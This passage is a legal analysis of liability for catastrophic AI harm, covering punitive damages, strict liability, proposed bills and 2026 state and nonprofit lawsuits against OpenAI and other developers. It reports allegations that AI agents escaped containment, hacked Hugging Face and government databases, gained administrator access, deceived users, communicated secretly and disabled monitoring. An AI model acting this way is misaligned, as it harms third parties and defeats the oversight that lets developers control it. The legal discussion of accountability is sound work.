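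A plaintiff might try to lower the ratio of punitive to actual damages by counting potential harm as well. In *TXO Production v. Alliance Resources* (1993), the Supreme Court upheld punitive damages 526 times the actual damages. It later described the ratio as about ten to one because it counted what the plaintiffs would have lost if the defendant's scheme had succeeded. But that was potential harm to the plaintiffs themselves. If a plaintiff had a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying in the AI disaster, and a court valued her life at $10 million, her share of the potential harm would be $1,000.

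*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) makes it harder still to count the potential harm to people outside the lawsuit. Jesse Williams smoked Marlboros and died of lung cancer in 1997. His widow sued the manufacturer for telling customers over some 40 years that no reliable evidence linked smoking to cancer, according to Gillman, Graber and Whittington's casebook extract *Philip Morris USA v. Williams*. An Oregon jury awarded her $821,000 in compensatory damages and $79.5 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court ruled that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a company for injuring people who are "strangers to the litigation" (quoted by the law firm Gibson Dunn, 2007). Jurors may still consider the danger to the public when they decide how reprehensible the conduct was, as Troutman's *U.S. Supreme Court Issues Punitive Damages Decision* explains.

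Weil could answer that an AI near miss hasn't injured any strangers, so the jury would be punishing the developer only for taking the risk. A judge might accept this distinction, but nearly all of the $95 billion comes from adding up what strangers stood to lose, which looks like the calculation the Court prohibited. The Court did not decide whether a ratio of about 100 to one was too high. Oregon's Supreme Court later upheld the award again, and the award stood. That is encouraging for plaintiffs with evidence of a long deception, but a ratio of 950 to one is far higher.

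Weil thinks a statute might satisfy the Court's concern about fair notice, since developers would know in advance what a near miss would cost them. It would also help with another test in *State Farm*, which compares punitive damages with the civil penalties for similar conduct. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation. A legislature could raise that cap, or make developers pay the state a separate charge for near misses. Judges would not have to compare that charge with one victim's injury, although they could still strike it down under the Constitution's ban on excessive fines.

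A legislature would also have to change how the law values death. Weil notes that in almost every state, wrongful-death damages leave out the value of the victim's life to the victim. Relatives can sue for what they lost, and the estate can sue for medical bills and suffering before death. If everyone died quickly and painlessly, damages under these rules would be zero. He doubts a judge would reach that result, but the same rules would undervalue the harm from a disaster that left survivors.

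### Strict liability or negligence

A court can award damages only if it has a legal basis for holding the developer liable, and the most widely available one is negligence. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) give the example of researchers who ask a model to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the containment and damages millions of machines. A jury could decide that the company should have contained it better.

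Weil thinks negligence is too narrow because the plaintiff has to identify a precaution that the developer should have taken. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether he was speeding or texting, but not whether his trip was worth the danger. A court would ask whether a developer ran the standard tests, but probably not whether it should have trained the model at all. If nobody yet knows how to make a certain kind of model safe, a developer could follow every industry practice, cause a disaster and owe no damages.

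He would instead apply strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, the rule that covers blasting with dynamite and keeping tigers. Under this rule, even a careful company pays for harm that results from the activity's special danger. This gives the company a reason to look for precautions nobody has invented yet, and to delay a model it can't make safe. Judges decide whether an activity qualifies by considering how large the risk is, whether reasonable care can reduce it, how common the activity is and how valuable it is to society.

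Weil believes that training some frontier models should qualify as an abnormally dangerous activity, which would make developers strictly liable, but concedes that courts are unlikely to agree under their current approach. Experts still argue about the dangers of AI, unlike those of dynamite, which are well known and agreed on. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts rarely apply this rule to a dangerous object after the company has sold it. The rule therefore fits a model that escapes during internal testing better than one that a customer misuses. Product liability normally doesn't cover such an escape.

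Strict liability might also discourage valuable work, because a developer would have to pay for every harm its model causes even if it couldn't charge for large benefits the model brings. Weil replies that governments can subsidise those benefits directly. A negligence rule can discourage developers from studying dangers, but legislators could reduce that problem by requiring them to investigate and document the risks.

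For containment failures like the Hugging Face hack, Weil probably exaggerates how weak negligence claims would be. A jury doesn't need a solution to AI safety to decide whether a company should have isolated a hacking test from the internet or stopped it sooner. Strict liability would matter more if an AI system passed every known test and then deceived its developer.

Van der Merwe and colleagues think regulation should be the main safeguard, with lawsuits filling the gaps. They worry that the developer most willing to release a model will often be the one that most underestimates its danger, and such a developer won't fear liability enough. Weil responds by proposing mandatory insurance, so that a more cautious company also has to approve the risk. But insurers may be unable to price a danger with no history, and they normally cap what they will pay. If they really will cover no more than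 about $10 billion, a requirement to insure for $100 billion would keep a model off the market unless the developer's investors put up the rest. Weil would accept that result, but the rule would then be close to the licensing system that van der Merwe and colleagues consider as one form of regulation.

### Bills to expand and limit liability

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, describes its model bill in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026). Frontier developers would be strictly liable if their models caused at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims wouldn't have to prove negligence or a defect, and developers couldn't argue in their defense that the model acted on its own. A company that published a model's weights would remain liable for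 five years for foreseeable catastrophes, including those caused by modified versions. Victims could bring class actions, and developers couldn't force their business customers to cover the cost.

The thresholds apply to one event or to any 12-month period. Read literally, the rule might cover a chatbot that contributed to 100 separate suicides in a year, if the families could prove causation.

The bill would help victims recover the money a developer has. Suppose victims of the disaster in the worked example would have a 30% chance of proving negligence. The developer's expected liability would then be $15 million per release, and strict liability would raise it to $50 million. But the bill applies only after a catastrophe, so it would do nothing about the other $950 million. The institute's summary mentions neither compulsory insurance nor extra damages for near misses.

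The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let injured people sue developers under federal law. It would settle the dispute over whether a chatbot is a product, so it is more useful to bereaved families than to people worried about catastrophes.

Rhode Island's S0358, another 2025 proposal, would have made a developer liable to non-users if its model did something that would be negligent or intentional wrongdoing in a human. According to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), the developer could be liable even if it had taken considerable care. The article argues that judges lack the expertise to set rules for AI, that differing state laws would burden small companies most, and that Congress should act instead. The concern about expertise would apply even more strongly to a jury estimating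 the chance of human extinction.

Weil himself points out that when legislators change injury law, they almost always make it harder to sue. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that a legal defence for certified developers, like the one proposed in California's SB 813, gives companies less reason to do more than the certifier requires, at a time when experts are still learning what works.

Illinois's SB 3444, as introduced in 2026, would protect frontier developers from liability for mass casualties or very large property damage if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. In the worked example, the expected liability for the disaster of a developer that met these conditions would fall from $50 million to zero. The protection wouldn't cover smaller accidents, so a legislature could in theory combine it with Weil's scheme. A developer that was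 careless but not reckless would then pay $95 billion after a near miss but nothing after the catastrophe.

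## State attorneys general and public nuisance

A state attorney general can ask a court to remove a danger to the public before anyone is hurt, while a family suing for damages has to wait for an injury. At least 11 states sued OpenAI between June and November 2026, all claiming that it had created a public nuisance. Ten of the suits are mainly about ChatGPT's effects on its users. Only California's directly challenges a catastrophic-risk practice, because it is about how OpenAI trains and tests its models.

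### Why a state needs no injured client

An attorney general represents the state, which has its own interest in the health and safety of its residents. In *Georgia v. Tennessee Copper* (1907), Georgia sued two companies whose smelters, just across the border in Tennessee, were killing Georgia's forests and crops with sulphur fumes. The state owned hardly any of the damaged land, but the Supreme Court ruled in its favor, reasoning that a state's interest in its earth and air doesn't depend on who owns the land.

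State law usually specifies the attorney general's power to sue. California's constitution makes the attorney general the state's chief law officer, and the California Civil Code lets authorized officials sue to abate (remove) a public nuisance. Florida's complaint against OpenAI relies on a similar statute and claims that the attorney general has wide discretion to decide which lawsuits the public interest requires.

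In California, private people can sue over a public nuisance only if their injury differs from everyone else's. Tamlyn Hunt faced a similar problem in Hawaii. He argued in Scientific American that releasing ever more capable AI without adequate safety measures interfered with public rights, but the judge saw no difference between his position and that of other residents. An attorney general could make Hunt's argument without showing such a difference.

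Attorneys general can also demand documents before suing. A coalition of 42 of them subpoenaed OpenAI in June 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida seeks court ruling to officially classify Sam Altman and ChatGPT*. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, can also supervise how it pursues its charitable purpose, because a nonprofit oversees the company. In 2025 they told OpenAI that safe deployment was part of that purpose and that they would enforce it, according to The Independent's *California and Delaware AGs warn OpenAI over ChatGPT safety*.

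These officials also have a reason not to sue. Investors put $366 billion of venture capital into AI in California in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). An attorney general who wins an order that slows those companies may have to explain the lost revenue to voters.

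### What makes something a public nuisance

Public nuisance began as a medieval English crime that covered things like blocking a highway or fouling a river. American courts commonly define it as an unreasonable interference with a right common to the general public. Florida's complaint uses a looser definition, "any annoyance to the community or harm to public health." In California, a state that wants a court to stop a public nuisance broadly has to show that:

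1. The defendant's conduct harms health, or obstructs people's use of property or public places.
2. It affects a whole community or a considerable number of people at the same time.
3. The interference is substantial, and unreasonable because the harm outweighs the conduct's usefulness to society.
4. The conduct was a substantial factor in causing the interference.

A right common to the public is more than a large number of private rights. The *Restatement of Torts*, an influential summary of American law, gives the example of a polluted stream. Pollution that kills the fish in a navigable river is a public nuisance because anyone may fish there, but pollution that merely stops a hundred landowners from using the water on their land isn't one for that reason alone. Under California's statute, the test is instead how many people the nuisance affects, so a plaintiff there may have an easier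 time.

Public nuisance law can reach conduct that no legislature has specifically banned. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), for example, the California Supreme Court upheld an order that barred gang members from gathering in a four-block area of San Jose. This flexibility is useful against a new technology, but it also makes it hard for a company to know in advance what the law forbids.

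### Stopping harm before it happens

The best-known case on future nuisances concerns a landfill in Wilsonville, Illinois, where SCA Services buried toxic chemical waste above an abandoned coal mine. The state's environmental agency had issued permits, but the village sued. Its experts testified that the mine could collapse and let the chemicals escape, or that the chemicals could react and explode. The company's experts disagreed. After a 104-day trial, the judge ordered SCA to close the site and dig up everything it had buried.

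The Illinois Supreme Court upheld the order in *Village of Wilsonville v. SCA Services* (1981). It held that a court can stop an activity before it causes harm if it is highly probable that the activity will lead to a nuisance. The court gave little weight to the landfill's permits. It also found that the landfill was already a nuisance, so the case is weaker support for a suit based only on future harm.

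Justice Howard Ryan agreed with the result but thought "highly probable" was too strict for a danger this serious. In his view, the more severe the harm, the less likely it has to be before a judge may act. Federal judges have reasoned similarly about standing, as in the Mountain States wildfire case. Ryan's approach would help a state that feared an AI catastrophe, but he wrote only for himself, and neither his opinion nor the majority's binds a California judge.

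*Koll-Irvine Center v. County of Orange* (1994), a California case, points the other way. The owners of a business park sued over jet fuel tanks at the airport next door, which they feared would explode. An appeals court held that fear of a future explosion couldn't support their private nuisance claim. It rejected their public nuisance claim because they were in no more danger than their neighbours. An attorney general wouldn't have to meet that last requirement, but OpenAI could still cite the case to argue that a danger has to interfere with people's lives now.

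### Lead paint and opioids

In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court applied public nuisance law to lead paint, rejecting sellers' argument that the law was meant for smoke and sewage, not dangerous products. Ten cities and counties, suing in the name of the people, blamed three companies for lead paint in old houses. The court held the companies liable because they had promoted the paint for use inside homes while knowing it would poison children. It treated the safety of housing as a concern of the whole community, even though each child was exposed in a private home.

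In *ConAgra*, the trial judge ordered the companies to put $1.15 billion into a fund to remove lead hazards. The appeals court limited the fund to houses built before 1951, and the companies later settled for $305 million. The case is useful to a state that wants to prevent harm because the fund was meant to make houses safe for children who might live in them later, rather than to compensate children who had already been poisoned.

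Oklahoma's Supreme Court took a much narrower view in 2021. A trial judge had ordered Johnson & Johnson to pay $465 million towards repairing the damage from the opioid epidemic. The court reversed the judgment by five votes to one, mainly because it thought that selling a lawful product rarely interferes with a public right, that a manufacturer can't control a drug after selling it, and that companies could otherwise face unlimited liability. It said that legislators and regulators should set opioid policy.

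Even after ConAgra, public nuisance claims can fail in California. In the same month as the Oklahoma ruling, a trial judge in Orange County rejected an opioid nuisance claim because the local governments hadn't shown that misleading marketing led to medically inappropriate prescriptions.

OpenAI would like judges to treat ChatGPT as Oklahoma's court treated opioids. But the argument that Johnson & Johnson couldn't control its pills after they were sold applies less well to a chatbot, because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own systems and can change how it behaves for every user. OpenAI's stronger argument is that each harmful conversation is between one user and a chatbot, so the injuries are private even if there are many of them.

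### Florida's suit

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. It named five OpenAI companies and Sam Altman personally, and brought ten claims, including unfair trade practices, negligence, design defect and public nuisance. The state says ChatGPT has encouraged suicide, helped mass shooters and made teenagers dependent on it. The Decoder's *Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI and CEO Altman* called the nuisance theory an unusual approach that could set a precedent.

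The complaint also briefly cites catastrophic risk. In its design-defect claim, Florida says that OpenAI and Altman themselves believe ChatGPT could cause human extinction, and that such dangers outweigh its benefits. This argument has a gap, because Altman's warnings have been about systems far more powerful than ChatGPT. The state wanted OpenAI to stop misleading people about ChatGPT's risks and to obtain parents' consent before collecting children's data. It also sought damages and penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, but did not originally ask for any limit on developing new models.

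OpenAI moved the case to federal court in July because one claim relied on a federal children's privacy law. A federal judge sent it back in September (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had deliberately brought only state-law claims, and in state court it won't have to satisfy federal standing rules.

Attorney General James Uthmeier went further on 28 September, requesting a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing any AI model without independent guardrails and approval, according to WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026). He cited the Hugging Face attack and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He also cited AI executives' calls for government action, arguing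 in the motion that "they have asked the government to tie them to the mast."

OpenAI answered that it had already paused training its most capable models the previous Friday, and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The pause makes an injunction look less urgent, but it also makes it harder for OpenAI to argue that a temporary halt would ruin the company.

The request has two legal weaknesses. Temporary orders normally protect what a plaintiff hopes to win at the end of the case, and Florida didn't ask for control over model development in its June complaint, so it may need to amend the complaint. Florida also assumes that somebody can approve a model, but the state has no agency that does this, so the judge would have to choose an outside body and decide what it should test. News coverage up to early December 2026 reports no ruling.

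### The eight suits of 14 October

On 14 October 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Four of the attorneys general had announced their plans together at the Iowa Capitol (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts*). The group included Republicans and Democrats.

The states say OpenAI broke consumer protection laws by misleading people about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance by endangering residents' health. Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026) reports that the states want changes to ChatGPT, civil penalties, damages and the profits OpenAI made from young users who were harmed. Some also want OpenAI to delete minors' personal information, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026).

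The newer suits seem to borrow from Florida's. Iowa's petition and Florida's complaint both include the phrase "mass shooters have been aided and abetted." But the newer suits could add the Hugging Face attack, which happened after Florida filed. RadarOnline's *OpenAI Hit With Lawsuit From 8 States* (2026) quotes a Kansas filing on AI agents that hacked other companies, deceived their users and invented secret ways to communicate.

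The states' demands go well beyond child safety. They want a court to stop OpenAI from building self-improving models "unless it can ensure those models are aligned with human values," according to a Reuters story in Report's *8 US states sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT harms young users* (2026). The quoted words are Reuters's summary, not a quotation from a complaint, and Reuters attributes the demand to the states as a group without specifying whether all eight make it.

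An order in those terms could stop some of OpenAI's most important research. There is no accepted test for whether a model is aligned with human values, or even agreement on whose values to use, so a promise to "ensure" alignment might be impossible to keep. The judge would also have to define self-improvement, which arguably covers both a model that writes some code for its successor and a far more dangerous one that runs a whole research programme without human help.

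The demand to stop research into self-improving models also has little to do with the harm in the rest of the case. A judge who found that ChatGPT encouraged teenagers to kill themselves could order changes to the way it talks to them, but stopping the research wouldn't make today's chatbot any safer. To justify the demand, the states would need evidence about the research itself, such as evidence about the agents described in the Kansas filing.

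This mismatch could matter most in a settlement. OpenAI might agree to age checks and a large payment, and the states might drop the demand about self-improvement in return. The states could tell voters that they had protected children, which is the aim of most of the claims. People who support the suits mainly because of catastrophic risk have reason to expect that outcome.

Oregon's suit doesn't appear to include such a demand. The state sued OpenAI on 17 November over harm to children and wants at least $2 billion and an injunction against misleading safety claims, according to Engadget's *Oregon is the latest state to sue OpenAI over child safety*. The suit cites a test of the version of ChatGPT for teenagers by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group. Given more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response, the chatbot offered no hotline or other resource 25% of the time,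 according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

| State | Filed in 2026 | Alleged nuisance | Reported demand about model development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | ChatGPT's effects on residents' health and safety | No new models without independent guardrails and approval (added in September) |
| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | 14 October | ChatGPT's effects on residents' health and safety | No self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that they are aligned |
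| California | 16 November | Unsafe development, training and testing | Develop and test models safely |
| Oregon | 17 November | ChatGPT's effects on children | None |

### People v. OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group, in San Francisco on 16 November. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first by any state over AI cyberattacks.

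The case centres on the Hugging Face attack of July 2026. OpenAI was testing experimental models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but hundreds of agents running on those models escaped and coordinated the attack, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI says it realised it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. The company announced the incident on 21 July.

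OpenAI doesn't deny that the attack happened. The company has called it a "warning shot" and said that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed. The dispute is over how much OpenAI is to blame. California says the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and knew that its models behaved unpredictably. The state alleges that OpenAI still tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems.

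California also alleges that the July attack was part of a pattern that includes the more than 80 losses of control OpenAI reported to investigators. Other agents allegedly broke into software repositories, websites and foreign government databases holding sensitive health information. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports an allegation that OpenAI's models took non-public data from Australian government websites in June, before the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents allegedly gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

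The complaint also quotes current and former OpenAI employees who see a meaningful risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term." California doesn't have to prove this will happen, because its case rests on intrusions that have already occurred.

Bonta opened a formal investigation in September and subpoenaed OpenAI soon afterwards. The complaint alleges that the company replied with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the suit survives a motion to dismiss, discovery could show how serious the 80 incidents were. This might be the most valuable result of the case for outside researchers, if the records become public.

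### The two claims and what California wants

California's first claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested models, and that it let its agents enter other people's systems without permission. The second claim is public nuisance. According to Reuters, the state says OpenAI interfered with Californians' use of property by disrupting local organizations and services.

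Bonta said he wanted a court to make OpenAI stop breaking the law, develop and test its models safely, and pay for its violations. The state is asking for injunctions, the return of money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, the surrender of any resulting profits, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

The size of the penalties depends heavily on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents once, the two defendants would pay a total of:

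80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

A single $2,500 penalty would barely affect OpenAI, but a court could count violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement. If a million Californians received one, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 billion for each defendant. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh, counting individual communications as violations.

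The nuisance claim is most useful as a way to get an injunction, which would do more than penalties to change how OpenAI tests its models. SB 53 only lets Bonta collect penalties when a developer violates the statute, but under nuisance law a judge can order a company to remove the danger.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the state had singled the company out. He said OpenAI had published a technical report, commissioned an independent one, notified the affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). On 16 September, two months before California sued, OpenAI introduced a framework for disclosing such incidents. No court has ruled on either claim.

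### Did the attack interfere with a public right?

OpenAI could argue that a break-in at Hugging Face harmed one company, which can sue for its own losses. A burglary at a shop isn't usually a public nuisance, even if the shop has many customers.

California answers in its complaint that a future escape could endanger any product or service that relies on a computer system or an internet connection, and so anyone who depends on the internet. This argument is strong on danger but weaker on interference, because most Californians probably noticed nothing in July. The state would do better to show how many people in California lost access to a service, had data exposed or paid to repair a system. The alleged attacks on public websites and shared software may help, since many people use those sites and programs at once.

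Location could also matter. The Australian databases are evidence that OpenAI's containment failed, but not that a community in California was harmed. OpenAI could say the same about some other victims.

Still, this case fits the traditional idea of a nuisance better than lead paint did. The paint companies sold a product that other people applied to their walls and then neglected. OpenAI allegedly ran the dangerous activity itself, and the agents escaped from its own test environment. That makes OpenAI more like the owner of the Wilsonville landfill. The Oklahoma court's concern about sellers who no longer control their products largely doesn't apply, because although OpenAI lost control of its agents, it was responsible for preventing that.

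### Was the risk unreasonable?

A developer needs to know whether its model can break into computers before millions of people use it, and a model trained to refuse hacking requests may appear less capable than it is. OpenAI therefore has a reasonable explanation when California complains that the company removes safeguards during experiments.

But such a laboratory also needs better containment than an ordinary one. California's claim is sensibly framed, since according to IBTimes UK the state says that the potential harm outweighs the social value of *unsafe* testing. The state has to show that OpenAI could have run the same tests with stronger isolation and closer monitoring, and that the added safety was worth the cost and delay. It doesn't have to persuade a judge that AI research or even hacking tests do more harm than good.

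OpenAI's own improvements will help California show this. After the attack, the company said it was creating "more isolated" environments and investing more to intervene sooner. OpenAI can reply that nobody knew before July that agents would cooperate to escape, and that hindsight makes the precautions look obvious. But the July attack will look much less like a surprise if engineers had reported earlier escapes and managers carried on with the same setup.

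### Is the danger continuing?

Like federal courts, California courts won't normally grant an injunction over past conduct unless the plaintiff shows that it will probably recur. OpenAI has paused some training, tightened its safeguards and promised more, so it can argue that the danger has passed.

A company usually can't defeat an injunction just by stopping the conduct once it is sued, because it could start again the next day. OpenAI says its pause is temporary, and the company decides when to end it. California also has evidence from after the first repairs, including the alleged escape of 20 September. According to the Associated Press, the state also alleges in its complaint that in early October OpenAI reported finding agents inside the company that could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A month later, the company published research finding that models become harder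 to supervise as they become more capable.

How well the repairs work makes a large difference. Suppose the 80 incidents occurred over one year and one in ten reached somebody else's system, which would be eight intrusions a year. If OpenAI's repairs prevented 90% of them, it would still expect 0.8 a year. If intrusions happen independently, the chance of at least one in the next year would be:

1 − e^(−0.8) ≈ 55%

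If the repairs prevented 99%, the chance would fall to about 8%. A judge could find recurrence probable in the first case but likely not in the second, unless he accepted Justice Ryan's view that a severe harm justifies acting on a lower probability. These figures are only illustrative. California would need the dates and details of the incidents to make a real estimate, which it says OpenAI won't provide.

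The estimate is harder still because safeguards that contain this year's agents may fail against next year's, so a few months without an incident wouldn't prove much. OpenAI could fairly reply that, by this reasoning, it could never show that the danger was over. A judge could address both concerns by requiring new evidence of containment whenever OpenAI tests a substantially more capable model.

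### Should a judge regulate AI development?

Judges have rejected nuisance suits that would have required them to act as regulators. In 2006 California's attorney general sued six carmakers and called global warming a public nuisance. A federal judge dismissed the case the next year because deciding how much greenhouse gas was unreasonable would have required policy choices that belonged to Congress and the president. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), the US Supreme Court blocked a federal nuisance suit over power plants' emissions because Congress had given EPA the job of regulating them. The Court also thought EPA was better equipped than judges to weigh the science and the costs.

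OpenAI can similarly argue that a judge who has never built an AI model would decide how to test one, probably after hearing experts who disagree. She would see one company's failures but not the effects of her order on research elsewhere. If every state's courts did this, developers could face a different safety rule in each state. The federal government is already looking for ways to displace state rules on AI.

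The argument is strong against Florida's request for outside approval of every new model and against the eight states' demand about self-improvement, because either would amount to a licensing system run by a judge. It is weaker in California's case because OpenAI's agents attacked identifiable victims, whereas greenhouse gases come from so many billions of sources that no single carmaker could be shown to have caused a particular flood. Also, no federal agency licenses AI training, so if courts left the matter to a regulator, OpenAI would in practice decide it.

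Much will depend on the order Bonta proposes. An order to "develop models safely" would be too vague for a judge to enforce. A narrower order could bar OpenAI from testing hacking agents on systems that can reach the internet, and require staff to watch the tests as they run and stop them if an agent escapes. A judge could check whether OpenAI had obeyed that order without deciding how fast AI should progress.

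### Why only OpenAI?

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some factual support. Reuters notes that other AI companies have also disclosed escapes by their agents, often weeks or months after they happened. But Bonta said in September that his office was also examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*. The July attack also gave him a well-documented reason to begin with OpenAI.

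OpenAI's objection that it was singled out probably won't help it much in court. A defendant can't escape liability by pointing out that others broke the same law, and prosecutors generally can't pursue every violator at once. OpenAI would need to show that Bonta chose it for an improper reason, such as to punish its speech.

It deserves more weight as a policy argument. An order against OpenAI alone could help a less careful rival get ahead, and OpenAI has said it wants rules for the whole industry. But better containment shouldn't cost a developer as much as a ban on training would, so the competitive harm might be small. Anthropic, Google and Meta are also based in California, and if a state appeals court upheld an order against OpenAI, the court's reasoning would bind California trial judges in later cases against them.

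## Nonprofit plaintiffs who claim no personal injury

On 12 November 2026, four days before California sued OpenAI, four nonprofits asked the same court to stop five developers from building more capable AI systems, a much broader order than the one California sought. The loss they report is money and staff time they had planned to spend on other work.

The nonprofits' suit resembles EDF's campaign against DDT more closely than any other AI case does, because advocacy groups are suing on the public's behalf to end a practice rather than collect damages. But EDF won by challenging a government registration, and frontier models have no such registration. The nonprofits rely instead on California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), which applies to almost any business.

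### The case against five developers

Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI are suing Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies. Public Citizen is the consumer group that lost the federal case over tyre-pressure warnings, and Heat Initiative campaigns for children's safety online. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case, and LASST's president, Tyler Whitmer, is another of the plaintiffs' lawyers.

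Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the Hugging Face attack, then lists four smaller incidents. AI agents allegedly tried to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, entered an Australian government health database, sent a false report to Philadelphia police, and got past a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. According to the news stories the complaint cites, all four involved models from OpenAI or Anthropic, so the plaintiffs will need other evidence against Google, Meta and SpaceX.

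Much of the complaint's opening consists of the companies' own warnings. It quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly." It also cites a document Anthropic filed for its planned sale of shares two days before the complaint. According to the complaint, Anthropic warned in that document that an AI catastrophe might be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover.

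These statements are good evidence that the companies knew about the danger, but weaker evidence of its size. Amodei was estimating how the whole future of AI might turn out, not how much risk Anthropic's next model would add. Companies also tend to list every conceivable danger when they sell shares, because investors can sue over omitted risks.

Private plaintiffs had asked for a freeze before. In June 2023 anonymous internet users asked a federal court in California to halt commercial access to OpenAI's products and further development of them until the company met certain conditions. Courthouse News' *OpenAI sued over data collection practices* reported that one condition was an independent council to approve uses of the products. The plaintiffs quoted the same remark by Altman, but most of their case was about privacy. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) lists the UCL alongside federal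 and state privacy laws. The plaintiffs dropped the suit that September, so no judge ruled on the freeze.

### The order they want

The nonprofits want two prohibitions, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). The first would bar the defendants from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than the most capable ones they had on the day of the complaint. The second would bar them from using AI systems to autonomously carry out or direct research on stronger systems.

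The first prohibition could have two meanings. If a judge compared each company with its own best model, a company that was behind on 12 November would have to stay behind. If she compared all five with the best model any of them had, the weaker companies could catch up, but none could surpass that model. The second interpretation would probably distort competition less, but it would allow more companies to build models at the most dangerous level reached so far.

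EconoTimes mentions no end date for the freeze. In a press release reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI*, Irreplaceable's director, Phil Aroneanu, said the freeze should last until AI "is under control" and Americans have a say in its future. A judge would need a more definite test for when to lift it.

The order is easier to defend than a ban because people could keep using today's models, much as Suffolk County could keep killing mosquitoes with other chemicals. They would give up whatever better models might have achieved in medicine and other fields, which nobody can measure reliably. The order would also cover five leading American developers, which partly answers OpenAI's complaint that the states have singled it out, but it wouldn't bind developers in China.

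Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported that Meta declined to comment and the other companies did not immediately respond. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) found no answer or ruling the day after the filing. California gives defendants 30 days to respond after they receive the complaint, so the first answers were not due until mid-December.

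Bot Mutiny also mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI company and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Competitors can violate antitrust law by agreeing to restrict what they produce. A company that wanted to slow down might therefore be legally safer following a court order than making an agreement with its rivals, although it would find it hard to admit this while fighting the lawsuit that sought the order.

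### Which law have the developers broken?

The UCL prohibits business practices that are unlawful, unfair or fraudulent, and a plaintiff has to prove only one of the three. *California AG's Legal Advisory on the Application of Existing Laws to AI* says that legislators deliberately used sweeping language to cover new kinds of wrongdoing. The nonprofits rely on the unlawful and unfair parts, according to the blogger Pascal Hetzscholdt (2026) in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*.

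Bot Mutiny lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful:

- recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors
- work towards artificial general intelligence or superintelligence
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that can get out of their developers' control

To show that a practice is unlawful under the UCL, a plaintiff has to point to another law that the practice breaks. Showing that it is dangerous isn't enough. Lawyers call this borrowing, and a plaintiff can borrow a law that it could not enforce directly. In *Stop Youth Addiction v. Lucky Stores* (1998), California's Supreme Court let a private group sue shops under the UCL for selling cigarettes to children, although the law against such sales was a criminal statute.

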